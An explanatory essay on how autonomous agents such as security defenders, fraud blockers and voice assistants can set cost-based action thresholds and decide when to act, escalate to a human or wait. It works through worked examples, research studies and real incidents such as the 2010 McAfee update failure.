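# Action Thresholds for Autonomous Agents When Errors Have Unequal Costs

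## What an action threshold is and how unequal costs move it

An action threshold is how probable a threat must be before an agent acts against it. A doctor applies one when starting treatment before the diagnosis is certain, and a bank's software applies one when it refuses a card payment that might be fraudulent. Autonomous agents also need one. These are programs that can block an account, quarantine a file or shut down a machine without a human approving each step. Such an agent works for a principal, the person or organisation whose tolerance for error it should follow. It can err by acting when there is no threat (a false positive) or by failing to act when there is one (a false negative). These errors rarely do equal harm, and decision theory provides a way to calculate the threshold from how much harm each does.

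Take an agent that watches a company's servers and may cut any of them off from the network. Isolating a server costs $20,000 of downtime whether or not there is an intruder on it. An undisturbed intrusion costs $400,000, and isolation prevents all of that damage. In thousands of dollars:

| | Intruder present | No intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate | 20 | 20 |
| Leave running | 400 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that an intruder is on the server, given everything the agent has observed. Isolating the server costs 20 whether or not there is an intruder. Leaving it running costs 400 if there is an intruder and nothing otherwise, so it costs 400p on average. The two options cost the same when 400p = 20, or p = 5%. At 3%, leaving the server running costs 12 on average, 8 less than isolating it. At 10%, leaving it running costs 40 on average, twice as much as isolating it.

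The agent should therefore isolate a server that is 90% likely to be healthy, because wrongly leaving it connected would do much more harm than wrongly isolating it. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, says the essence of cost-sensitive decisions is that it can be best to act as if one thing were true even when another is more probable.

### The general rule

The same reasoning works for any costs, provided that the agent measures each mistake against the best action in that situation. If there is no intruder, the best action is to leave the server running, at a cost of 0, so a false positive costs 20 − 0 = 20. If there is an intruder, the best action is to isolate, which still costs 20, so a false negative costs 400 − 20 = 380. Write c_FP and c_FN for these two amounts. An agent that acts risks c_FP with probability 1 − p, and an agent that holds back risks c_FN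 with probability p. It should act when

p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP.

Multiplying out the right-hand side and moving p × c_FP to the left gives p × (c_FP + c_FN) > c_FP, and so

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

For the server this is 20 / (20 + 380), again 5%. At exactly 5% the agent can do either.

The cost ratio, c_FN divided by c_FP, is enough to determine the threshold. Here the ratio is 19, so the threshold is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. A ratio of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a ratio of 4 at 20% and a ratio of 99 at 1%. When false positives cost more than false negatives, the threshold is above 50%. With a ratio of one quarter, for example, the agent should wait until it is 80% sure.

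For choosing an action, the table's four entries reduce to one number. Adding the same amount to both entries in a column raises the cost of both actions equally in that situation, so it doesn't change which action costs less. The agent can therefore subtract 20 from the intruder column, which leaves 380 and 20 as the only nonzero entries. Multiplying the whole table by a positive constant doesn't change the decision either, just as switching currencies wouldn't, so only the ratio of 380 to 20 matters. Elkan reaches the same result from the formula, showing that a two-by-two cost table has essentially one degree of freedom that affects decisions.

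Halving both costs therefore leaves the threshold unchanged. With isolation at 10 and an intrusion at 200, the threshold is 10 / 200, still 5%. Halving only the damage from an intrusion doubles the threshold to 20 / 200, or 10%. The size of the costs does affect regret, the extra expected cost of a decision compared with the best one available. An agent that leaves a server running at p = 10% has a regret of 20 under the original costs and 10 when both are halved.

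The formula also assumes that each mistake costs more than the correct decision. If isolation cost 500, it would cost more than the intrusion itself, and the agent should never isolate, even when certain of an intrusion.

### Getting the costs right

A correct isolation still has a cost, which is easy to overlook because the agent did the right thing. Counting that cost as zero raises the cost of a false negative from 380 to 400 and lowers the threshold from 5% to 20 / 420, or 4.8%. The difference is small here, but if isolation cost 200, the correct threshold would be 200 / 400, or 50%, and the same mistake would lower it to 200 / 600, or 33%. The error grows with the cost of isolation, so it is largest when a principal would most want to avoid it.

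Elkan found a related error in the German credit dataset, a collection of loan applications that researchers use to test learning algorithms. Its cost table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to turning away someone who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. But refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash whoever the applicant is, so both entries for refusal should be equal. Elkan shows the error by comparing two groups of four customers. One customer of each of the four kinds leaves the bank 4 worse off, and four repaid loans leave it 4 better off, a difference of 8. The table gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of 6. The table still produces the right threshold for refusing a loan, a one in six probability of default, because the formula needs only the differences between costs, and those are correctly 5 and 1. This means such a table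 can be used to choose between actions but not to add up their costs.

Costs may also vary from case to case, so the same rule can produce different thresholds. In Elkan's card-payment example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing an honest one loses $20 by annoying the customer, approving an honest one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. Under the formula, the bank should refuse a $10 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 40%, a $100 payment above 15% and a $1,000 payment above 4%. Similarly, an agent that guards both a payroll server and a machine that could be offline for a day without disrupting anyone needs a different threshold for each.

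### Where the probability comes from

The costs set the threshold. Whether a particular server exceeds it depends on p, which depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common intrusions are among the cases the agent sees.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, works through a hypothetical installation that logs a million records a day and has two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. If a second detector also catches every intrusion but raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are real. An agent with the server costs above should isolate the server on an alarm from the first detector and ignore an alarm from the second.

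The calculation is easiest with odds. The odds of an intrusion after seeing some evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is with an intruder than without one. A 5% threshold means odds of 1 to 19. At Axelsson's base rate, evidence must be about 2,600 times more probable with an intruder than without one to justify isolation. A detector that catches 70% of intrusions can therefore raise at most about one false alarm per 3,800 harmless records.

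The rule also assumes that the agent's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match actual frequencies. Of all the servers to which the agent gives a 5% chance of an intruder, about one in twenty should have one. If the probabilities are too high or too low, the agent's real threshold shifts even though the costs haven't changed. According to *Minimum Viable Model Estimates for Machine Learning Projects* (2021), a well-calibrated estimator with a threshold set from the cost table can generally replace a model trained specially for unequal costs.

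### Detector, cutoff and threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cutoff at which to act. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In their simplified drawing, normal eyes have readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. Unless it changes the test, a clinic can find more glaucoma only by lowering its cutoff, which also flags more healthy people.

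The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off as the share of real cases the detector catches against the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags, for every possible cutoff. Changing the cutoff moves the detector to a different point on the same curve, and only better evidence, or better use of it, raises the curve. In an example from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist who orders further examination at a 5% probability of breast cancer catches 80 of every 100 cancers and flags 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the cutoff to 2% raises those figures to 95 and 50 without changing the radiologist's skill at reading mammograms.

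Three things are easy to run together here: how good the detector is, where its score cutoff sits, and what probability justifies acting. The link between them is the slope of the ROC curve, which at any point equals the likelihood ratio of a score exactly at the cutoff. Writing b for the base rate, the best cutoff is where

slope = (1 − b) / b × c_FP / c_FN.

Swets and colleagues credit this formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 for electronic signals. It is the 5% rule expressed in terms of scores rather than probabilities. If 1% of servers have an intruder, the slope should be 99 / 19, or about 5.2.

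To see the three come apart, suppose that scores follow bell curves of equal width, with healthy servers averaging 0 and compromised servers averaging some higher number, the separation, in units of one standard deviation. For this case Kaivanto and Kwon (2015), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch*, give an explicit formula for the best cutoff: half the separation, plus the natural logarithm of the required slope divided by the separation. Applied to the server, with isolation at 20 throughout, it gives these results:

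| Separation | Base rate | Cost of intrusion | Probability threshold | Score cutoff | Intrusions caught | Healthy servers isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 400 | 5% | 2.15 | 12% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 1% | 400 | 5% | 1.83 | 57% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 5% | 400 | 5% | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 1% | 200 | 10% | 2.20 | 42% | 1.4% |

Doubling the separation lowers the cutoff and raises the share of intrusions caught from 12% to 57%. Raising the base rate to 5% lowers the cutoff again, and the agent isolates nearly five times as large a share of healthy servers. The threshold, the probability at which isolation becomes worthwhile, stays at 5% through both changes and moves only in the last row, where an intrusion does half the damage.

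The weak detector's cutoff is also further from the midpoint between the two averages. It is 1.65 above the midpoint, compared with 0.83 for the better detector at the same base rate and costs. *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory* (Lynn and Barrett, 2014) describes this inverse relation between bias and sensitivity as a feature of optimal decisions. A cutoff far from the midpoint can therefore be the right response to poor evidence, and does not prove an extreme attitude to risk.

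When a detector's score looks like a probability, it can be easy to confuse the score cutoff with the action threshold. Suppose engineers trained a detector on data in which half the servers were compromised, then installed it where only 1% are. Elkan proves a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another, and it converts a score of 84% in training to a probability of about 5% in use. To apply an action threshold of 5%, the engineers should therefore set the score cutoff at 84%.

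Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, apply the whole method to network security. They use ROC curves resembling those of two detectors from a 1998 evaluation sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In that evaluation, 43 of 660,000 network sessions in a day were attempted intrusions. They assume that ignoring an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm, so the threshold for responding is about a 0.2% chance of an intrusion. The better detector, at its best setting, catches 72% of intrusions and raises false alarms on 15 of every 100,000 harmless sessions. An alarm at that setting means a 24% chance of an intrusion, far above the threshold. If responding to one false alarm costs 1 unit, the expected cost per session is 0.009, compared with 0.033 for an administrator who never responds.

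Ulvila and Gaffney also found that if fewer than about one session in 15 million were an intrusion, the administrator should ignore every alarm. If more than 0.71% were, the administrator should treat every session as an intrusion, because even without an alarm the probability of an intrusion would be above 0.2%. At that point the better detector is worth no more than the worse one, since neither changes what the administrator does. Ulvila and Gaffney therefore reject the area under the ROC curve, a popular summary of detector quality, as a measure of a detector's usefulness, which also depends on the costs and the base rate.

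Kaivanto and Kwon find the same extreme in environmental policy. In its mild form, the precautionary principle allows governments to act against serious threats without full scientific certainty. Kaivanto and Kwon argue that this form recommends intervening whatever the evidence shows, as a cost calculation would when a missed threat is costly enough and the evidence is weak enough.

### Origins of the rule

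The 5% in the server example is unrelated to the 5% of statistical significance. A significance level limits how often a test raises a false alarm when there is no threat, while an action threshold applies to the probability of a threat given the evidence. Kaivanto and Kwon trace the significance convention to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who called one in twenty a convenient limit in 1925 and whose printed tables helped entrench it. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wrote in 1933 that the investigator should balance the two kinds of error to suit the problem, but they gave no procedure for assigning costs to them.

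Abraham Wald supplied the missing framework in a 1939 paper that treated estimation and hypothesis testing as cases of one general decision problem, according to a biography in the University of St Andrews archive on the history of mathematics. Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949) defines a loss for each combination of a true state and a decision. The simplest version assigns a loss of 0 to any correct decision and 1 to any wrong one. With two actions, weighting both errors equally in this way puts the threshold at 50%.

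Signal detection theory addresses the problem for observers who have to pick a faint signal out of noise. David Green and John Swets wrote its standard textbook in 1966. The theory's central distinction is between sensitivity, the ability to tell two states of the world apart, and the criterion the observer sets for responding (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024, *Optimal Metacognitive Decision Strategies in Signal Detection Theory*).

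Medical researchers stated the rule directly in probabilities. A National Academies text credits papers by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer from 1975 and 1980 with the idea of a treatment threshold, a probability of disease below which a doctor withholds treatment and above which the doctor offers it. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) replaced the single threshold with two to allow a third option, ordering a test first.

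Elkan combined these ideas for machine learning in 2001. Standard learning algorithms maximize the share of correct predictions, which implies a 50% threshold regardless of what the mistakes cost. One common remedy was to change the mix of training examples. By Elkan's formula, an engineer who wants a 5% threshold should cut the harmless examples to one nineteenth of their number. But Elkan also argues that rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce, and recommends training on the original data and applying the cost-based threshold to the resulting probabilities. The documentation of scikit-learn, an open-source machine-learning library, still uses Elkan's problem to teach programmers how to tune a threshold.

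## How acting differs from raising an alert

Most security software monitors for problems and alerts someone. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, Kott (2023) describes an agent that would be "a doer, not merely a watcher", planning and carrying out its own response to an attack. Kott concedes that existing tools already do a little of this when they drop suspicious connections or quarantine files.

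A false alert takes some of an analyst's time but has no further effect if the analyst sees that nothing is wrong. A false isolation costs $20,000 in downtime, which starts before anyone has investigated. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) makes a similar distinction for language models. A reader can notice a wrong answer in a chat and discard it, but when a model with access to tools deletes a record or triggers a payment, the effects last beyond the conversation.

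The cutoff for raising an alert can be low because a false alert costs little, say $50 of an analyst's time. If an engineer then connects the same alerts to an isolation command, and each false positive now costs $20,000, the old cutoff is too low.

A mistaken action often also harms people who have no dealings with the agent or its principal. On May 19, 2026, an automated action at Google Cloud suspended many accounts, including that of Railway, a company that hosts software for other businesses. Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) says the suspension was a mistake. Railway regained access within twenty minutes of the first failures, but the outage lasted about eight hours and spread to customers whose software ran on Amazon's servers or Railway's own. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) reports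 that Railway had 3 million users and that Google had given no public explanation, so it is unclear whether a threat detector caused the suspension.

A principal has to decide how much other people's losses count. Leaving them out of the table counts them as zero. If isolating the server also costs customers $30,000, and the principal counts their losses like its own, the cost of acting rises from $20,000 to $50,000 and the threshold rises from 5% to 12.5%.

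### How much of the loss the action prevents

The 5% threshold was based on the assumption that isolation prevents all of the damage from an intrusion. But the intruder may already have copied the data or may control a second server.

Let L be the loss from an undisturbed intrusion, e the fraction of that loss that acting prevents, and k the cost of acting, which the principal pays whether or not there is an intruder. Holding back costs pL on average. Acting costs k + p(1 − e)L, because the rest of the loss still occurs if there is an intruder. Acting is cheaper when

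p × e × L > k, or p > k / (eL).

With k = 20, L = 400 and e = 1, the threshold is the original 5%. If isolation prevents only half the damage, e = 0.5 and the threshold rises to 20 / 200, or 10%. Under the general rule, a false positive still costs 20, but a false negative now costs 180 instead of 380, because isolating during an intrusion still leaves the principal 220 worse off. If isolation prevents 5% of the damage or less, it saves no more than it costs, so the agent has no reason to isolate even when it is certain of an intrusion.

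Overestimating how well an action works makes an agent act too readily, just as overestimating the threat does. If isolation prevents only a quarter of the damage but an engineer assumes it prevents all of it, the engineer will set the threshold at 5% instead of 20%.

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested automated defenders on a network of 37 virtual machines in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, and found that defensive actions fell short in several ways. The first version of their isolation command also cut a machine off from the monitoring system, so the defender stopped receiving alerts from it. The simulated employees could at first turn machines back on, and they undid the defender's shutdowns. Some commands never ran. A command that has no effect and causes no disruption doesn't change the threshold, because k and e shrink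 together. A shutdown that interrupts everyone's work but fails to keep the attacker out raises the threshold.

### A threshold for each action

The same study also shows why an agent with several possible actions needs several thresholds. An outside party, which had also designed the network's functions, rated the confidentiality, integrity and availability of each type of machine from 1 to 5, and Nyberg and colleagues turned these ratings into penalties. Each time step in which the attacker controls a machine adds a penalty equal to the sum of its confidentiality and integrity ratings. Each time step in which the machine is shut down adds its availability rating, and each time step in which its connections to other parts of the network are restricted adds half that. Restriction also protects the machine less than a shutdown does, because other machines on the same part of the network can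 still reach it.

When one action costs more than another but is more effective, the agent should choose it only if the extra protection is worth the extra cost. The threshold for moving from restriction to shutdown is the difference in their costs divided by the difference in the losses they prevent. The following table applies this to four machines in the study, assuming that shutdown prevents all of the loss and restriction prevents 60% of it. Here p is the probability that the attacker will control the machine unless the agent acts.

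| Machine | Cost of attacker's control | Cost of shutdown | Restrict above | Shut down above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | 5 | 2 | 33% | 50% |
| Mail server | 7 | 3 | 36% | 54% |
| Payroll server | 7 | 5 | 60% | 89% |
| File server | 4 | 4 | 83% | never |

If shutdown were the only option for the payroll server, its threshold would be 5 / 7, or 71%. If the agent can also restrict the server, it should do so at 60% and wait until 89% to shut it down. This holds only if restriction prevents enough of the loss to justify its cost. If restriction cost half as much as shutdown but prevented less than half the loss, the agent should never use it.

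The thresholds in the table are high because they are based only on damage to the machine itself. An attacker who can move on to other machines does more damage, which lowers every threshold.

In the experiments, an automated attacker worked on the network for two hours at a time while simulated employees sent emails and opened files. One defender took a defensive action whenever it received an alert about a machine. Against an attacker heading straight for the payroll server, this roughly halved the damage, from 2,883 to 1,479. The defensive actions cost 8,046, so the total was more than three times the cost of doing nothing. On these averages, the attack would have to do almost six times as much damage before responding to every alert was worthwhile. Much of the cost came from false alerts that the employees' ordinary work set off. Without the employees, the defender's total cost was about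 half as high.

Nyberg and colleagues deliberately linked most alerts to possible attacks, preferring false alerts to missed attacks, which is reasonable when a person reads the alerts. Five people with experience of analysing logs also tried the task and were far more selective. The three who faced the same attacker had an average total cost of 2,956, about the same as doing nothing. Against an attacker that explored the network more widely, the total cost was 10,875 for doing nothing, 12,157 for the rule-following defender, and an average of 2,875 for the other two people. Five people are too few to show how well human defenders do in general, but the gap is large.

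The researchers also trained two defenders by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the costs of its actions. The one trained in a simulation without false alerts did worse than the simple rule. The other, trained with a 1% rate of false and missed alerts, acted less often and had lower total costs than the rule against both attackers. Its costs against the attacker heading for the payroll server were still about twice those of doing nothing.

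### An approved migration mistaken for ransomware

People can be more selective partly because they have information that the detector lacks. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that may isolate machines without approval if it can quickly reverse the step. The agent detects mass file renaming on a critical application server, a possible sign of ransomware (software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment for them). It cuts the server off from the network, ends its users' sessions and freezes the account that the application runs under. But the renaming was part of a bulk file migration that the company had approved, and the isolation disrupts a service that customers rely on.

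Kang and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenario, but some made-up numbers show what went wrong. Suppose that ransomware strikes this server in one hour out of 100,000 and always renames files in bulk. Isolation costs 50, because customers depend on the server, and prevents half of a loss of 400, because some files are already encrypted by then. The threshold is 50 / 200, or 25%. Whether renaming should trigger isolation then depends on how often it has a harmless cause:

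| Migration calendar | Chance of harmless mass renaming in that hour | Probability of ransomware after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Shows no migration | 1 in 50,000 | 33% |
| Shows a migration | certain | 0.001% |
| Unavailable | about 1 in 500 | 0.5% |

The last row assumes that migrations take up one hour in 500. An agent that has no calendar and treats its absence as evidence that no migration is under way calculates 33% and isolates the server. The correct figure is 0.5%, far below the threshold.

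SecODD borrows an idea from the regulation of self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only under conditions defined in advance. For a security agent, these conditions specify which assets it may act on, when, using what kinds of data and with which responses. In the scenario, the company's list left out the migration. When Kang and colleagues audit the case, the logs, the arrangements for human intervention and the ability to reverse the isolation all pass, even though the service went down.

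They recommend that the agent only propose actions when information about planned changes is missing, which fits the last row of the table. They also recommend requiring two independent signs of ransomware before isolation. If the second sign is 100 times more likely with ransomware than without it, the probability in the last row rises from 0.5% to 33%, and the agent should isolate the server. But a sign that a migration also produces, such as heavy disk activity, would add almost no evidence. When the calendar shows no migration, renaming alone justifies isolation, but the two-sign requirement would keep the agent from acting on it.

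They also recommend suspending the agent's authority after repeated false positives on the same kind of critical machine. Someone has to identify the false positives for this to work.

### Blocked cases hide their outcomes

When a bank approves a fraudulent payment, the customer usually complains and the bank learns of its mistake, but when it blocks a payment, nobody finds out what would have happened. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes that a blocked transaction is only suspected fraud, so a company can't treat it as a confirmed example when training its next model. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the decision determines which cases receive a label.

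Suppose a bank handles 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its agent blocks 400 payments, 80 of them fraudulent and 320 honest, and approves the other 20 fraudulent ones. If every fraud victim reports the fraud but only 5% of the honest customers complain about being blocked, the bank will record 20 missed frauds and 16 false blocks. From these records, 96% of the blocks appear correct, when only 20% were. An agent that used the records to adjust its threshold would conclude that it was blocking too little.

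In server security, false negatives can also go uncounted, because a quiet intruder on a server that the agent left running may never be detected. If the agent isolates a server, investigators can examine it and find out whether there was an intruder, unless someone has already wiped it.

The lack of outcomes also affects published figures. *PixSim* (2026), which simulates fraud in Brazil's instant-payment system, reports finding no figure for the value of fraud that banks had stopped before payments went through, in either a banking-industry survey or its archive of central bank documents. False blocks are easy to count in a simulation because the true status of every payment is known. In one test, the pattern of fraud shifted after the detector was trained, and false blocks rose by 5% to 14%, a change that a real bank could easily miss.

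One remedy is to approve a random share of payments regardless of their score. In the example above, approving 5% of the payments the agent would have blocked would let 20 through. About 4 would be fraudulent and 16 honest, which would be enough to show that the 96% figure was badly wrong, but the bank would lose the money from those 4 frauds.

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that a payment system's records alone cannot guarantee that its current error rate is below a given limit. Nobody has yet established the true status of the payments the system is handling now. Unless something is known about how their outcomes relate to those already seen, the records are consistent with every current decision being right and with every one being wrong.

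Deng's solution combines randomly chosen audits with an explicit assumption about how fast the error rate can change after an audit. The system automates a type of decision only when the audits support it, and analysts handle the rest. In tests on three sets of financial data, with simulated audits and the error rate assumed to stay constant, the system automated 67% to 84% of decisions. Analysts still reviewed 24% to 46% of cases, because the audits also take work. More audits build the evidence needed for automation faster, but they use up more of the time that automation is supposed to save.

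### One faulty rule on many machines

A correct count of past errors can still understate the risk if the errors happen all at once. Suppose an agent protects 1,000 servers and wrongly isolates an average of one a month. If the mistakes are independent, the agent will make a few in a typical quarter and almost never ten in a month. But if they all come from one rule that every server shares, it may make none for decades and then wrongly isolate all 1,000 servers on the same day. If the chance of this is 1 in 1,000 each month, there is a 90% chance that the first 100 months pass without an error.

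The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, so if the costs added up, the average loss would be the same too, and the threshold would stay at 5%. But a company that can manage without one server usually can't manage without all of them, and it doesn't have enough technicians to repair 1,000 at once. If isolating all of them costs $100 million instead of $20 million, the cost per server is $100,000 and the threshold for isolating them together is $100,000 / $400,000, or 25%. The damage from an intrusion can also grow faster than the number of servers, which would lower the threshold.

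When servers share a rule, one fault in it can also set off every alarm, so a thousand alarms are not a thousand separate pieces of evidence. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that today's update contains a faulty rule that raises an alarm on every server, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that an intruder reaches every server today. If all 1,000 alarms go off and these are the only possible causes, the probability of an intrusion is 1 in 11, or 9%. An agent that considers each server separately would isolate all of them, because 9% is above the 5% threshold, while an agent that considers the combined cost would leave them running.

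Kang and colleagues describe one such scenario, in which a computer clock drifts during maintenance and causes many login codes to fail. An agent mistakes the failures for an attack and revokes credentials across the organisation, with no limit on how many accounts it can lock at once. They recommend allowing the agent to take this action only if two people approve it, and using narrower measures such as slowing down login attempts or blocking particular sources.

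The antivirus company McAfee caused a real failure of this kind on April 21, 2010. An update to its business software misidentified svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run, as a virus. *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a notice from the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, says the failure occurred when the software tried to clean the file. Svensson reported for the Associated Press, in *McAfee Antivirus Program Goes Berserk, Freezes PCs*, that computers in companies, hospitals and schools around the world were stuck restarting themselves. McAfee couldn't say how many were affected, but online posts suggested at least thousands and possibly hundreds of thousands.

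After a faulty McAfee antivirus update, about a third of the hospitals in Rhode Island postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients who didn't have traumas, according to Deccan Herald's *McAfee antivirus program goes berserk*. In many offices, technicians had to repair the computers one by one. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* says the tool that companies used to distribute McAfee's updates probably spread the faulty one faster, but couldn't reverse it because the affected computers lost their network connections.

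In November 2025, Microsoft's Defender antivirus also wrongly flagged activity in svchost.exe. York University's *Microsoft Defender False Positive Detections on PowerShell and svchost* (2025) describes a widespread problem that caused periodic notifications and may have stopped webcams from working.

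## Asking, waiting and taking reversible steps

An agent that suspects an intruder can isolate the server, leave it running, or put off the choice and ask an analyst, which security teams call escalation. It therefore needs two thresholds for how likely an intrusion is. It leaves the server running below the low one, asks between the two, and isolates the server without asking above the high one.

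For the same server, isolation costs 20 (in thousands of dollars) and an undisturbed intrusion costs 400, so an agent that must decide alone should isolate when the probability of an intrusion, p, is above 5%. Suppose that asking an analyst costs 2 and that the analyst answers immediately and is always right. Asking then costs 2 + 20p on average, because the server is isolated only if there is an intruder. Leaving the server running costs 400p on average, so asking is cheaper when p is above about 0.53%. Isolating without asking always costs 20, so asking is cheaper when p is below 90%. The agent should leave the server running below about 0.5%, isolate above 90% and ask in between.

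Few analysts answer immediately. If an intruder adds 38 to the damage during the wait, asking costs 2 + 58p. Asking is then better than isolating only when 58p is below 18, so the upper limit for asking falls from 90% to 31%. The lower limit rises only from 0.53% to 0.58%.

| Probability of an intruder | Leave running | Isolate | Ask, immediate answer | Ask, delayed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
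| 0.3% | 1.2 | 20 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 4 | 20 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 5% | 20 | 20 | 3 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 200 | 20 | 12 | 31 |
| 95% | 380 | 20 | 21 | 57 |

For the general rule, let a be the cost of asking and d the damage an intruder does during the wait. Measured against the best action in each situation, asking costs a + dp, holding back costs p × c_FN and acting costs (1 − p) × c_FP. Asking is the cheapest of the three when

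a / (c_FN − d) < p < (c_FP − a) / (c_FP + d).

If the left side is larger than the right, the agent should not ask at any probability. The simplest check is at the ordinary threshold, 5% for the server, where deciding alone has the highest expected regret. Acting and holding back both have an expected regret there of c_FP × c_FN / (c_FP + c_FN), which is 19. If asking costs more than that at 5%, it isn't worthwhile at any probability. An immediate answer is therefore worth up to 19, and a question that costs 2 can be worthwhile as long as the delay does less than 340 of damage.

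Decision theorists call the expected saving from an answer the value of information, and it is zero if the answer couldn't change what the agent does. A perfect answer about the server is worth 19 at a probability of 5%, 3.8 at 1% and only 1 at 95%, where the agent would isolate the server anyway and would nearly always be right.

The damage from a delay depends on the attacker's speed. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 29 minutes between an intruder's first access and its move to a second machine, and a fastest observed time of 27 seconds. Suppose these times follow an exponential distribution with that average, and that isolating the first server no longer saves the 380 once the intruder has moved on. The expected damage from a three-minute wait is then about 37, close to the figure above. For a thirty-minute wait it is about 245, and the agent should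 ask only at probabilities between 1.5% and 6.8%. If the analyst takes longer than about 65 minutes, the agent should never ask.

### Rules for declining, testing and asking

In a 1970 paper on automatic recognition, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. Under this rule, known as the reject option, the classifier declines when its most probable label isn't probable enough. If a wrong label is ten times as bad as declining, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

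*The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, by Pauker and Kassirer, derives two thresholds for a doctor who can order a test. Both depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the benefits and risks of treatment.

The analyst's answer, like a test result, can be wrong. Suppose the analyst responds immediately but misses 10% of intruders and orders the isolation of 5% of healthy servers. The misses cost 38 on average when there is an intruder, the same as the delay did, and the false isolations cost 1 on average when there isn't. The agent should now ask when the probability of an intruder is between 0.9% and 30%, which makes this analyst about as useful as the slower one who is never wrong.

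These figures are for an analyst whose error rates are fixed. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the same assumption leads doctors to test too little. Many medical tests return a number, and the best cutoff for a positive result depends on how probable the disease was before the test. Adjusting the cutoff to that probability makes the test more useful, so it is worth ordering over a wider range of probabilities. Asking an analyst should likewise be worthwhile over a wider range if the agent includes its probability with the question and the analyst takes it into account.

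Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied the choice between acting, asking and doing nothing to LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft Outlook. LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability and the expected costs and benefits, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz's threshold for acting is the general rule for the server, stated in terms of benefits instead of costs.

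LookOut also limited how much its questions interrupted users and how much work its mistakes caused them. If the user ignored a question, the program withdrew it after a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. Horvitz recommends that an uncertain program do less but do it correctly, so that the user has less to undo.

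### When the question fails

Voice assistants have to allow for people who don't answer or who answer unclearly. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, adapt Chow's rule to an assistant that has heard a request and can act on it or ask about it. A correct action gains G, a wrong one costs C, and a question costs κ in the user's effort. If questions always settle the matter, acting gives pG − (1 − p)C on average and asking gives G − κ, so the assistant should act when

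p ≥ 1 − κ / (G + C).

Now suppose that a question succeeds with probability q and that the assistant otherwise stays silent, which costs M because the user did want something. Asking then gives qG − (1 − q)M − κ, and the threshold becomes

1 − ((1 − q)(G + M) + κ) / (G + C).

With G = 1, κ = 0.3 and M = 0, the thresholds are:

| Chance that the question succeeds | Act above, if a mistake costs 1 | Act above, if a mistake costs 10 |
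|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 97% |
| 80% | 75% | 95% |
| 50% | 60% | 93% |

An assistant should therefore act more readily when its questions often fail, though the difference is small for an action that does serious harm if it is wrong. This formula compares acting only with asking, and asking is better than silence only if q is above κ / (G + M), which is 30% here. If questions never succeeded, an assistant following the formula would take such an action at a probability of 88%, even though silence is better than acting at any probability below 91%.

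Latif and colleagues also show why good speech recognition isn't enough. Acting is right only if the speaker was addressing the assistant, was entitled to make the request and said what the assistant heard. If these conditions are independent and each has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is 86%, short of the 97% required for a high-stakes action. In tests on recorded audio, assistants that checked these conditions before acting carried out 7% to 10% of remarks meant for someone else, versus 41% without the checks. They still served 83% to 85% of valid requests, assuming their clarifying questions succeeded.

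On a long task, an agent must also decide how often to ask. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) points out that Horvitz's model covers single decisions, while an agent may take 30 steps in which one early mistake ruins everything after it. Suppose that each step has a 3% chance of going wrong, a check takes as long as three steps, and the agent must redo everything since the last successful check when it finds a mistake. Checking after every ten steps then takes as long as 53 steps on average. Checking only at the end takes 82, because the agent usually has to start again, and checking after every step takes 124, because most of the time is spent on checks.

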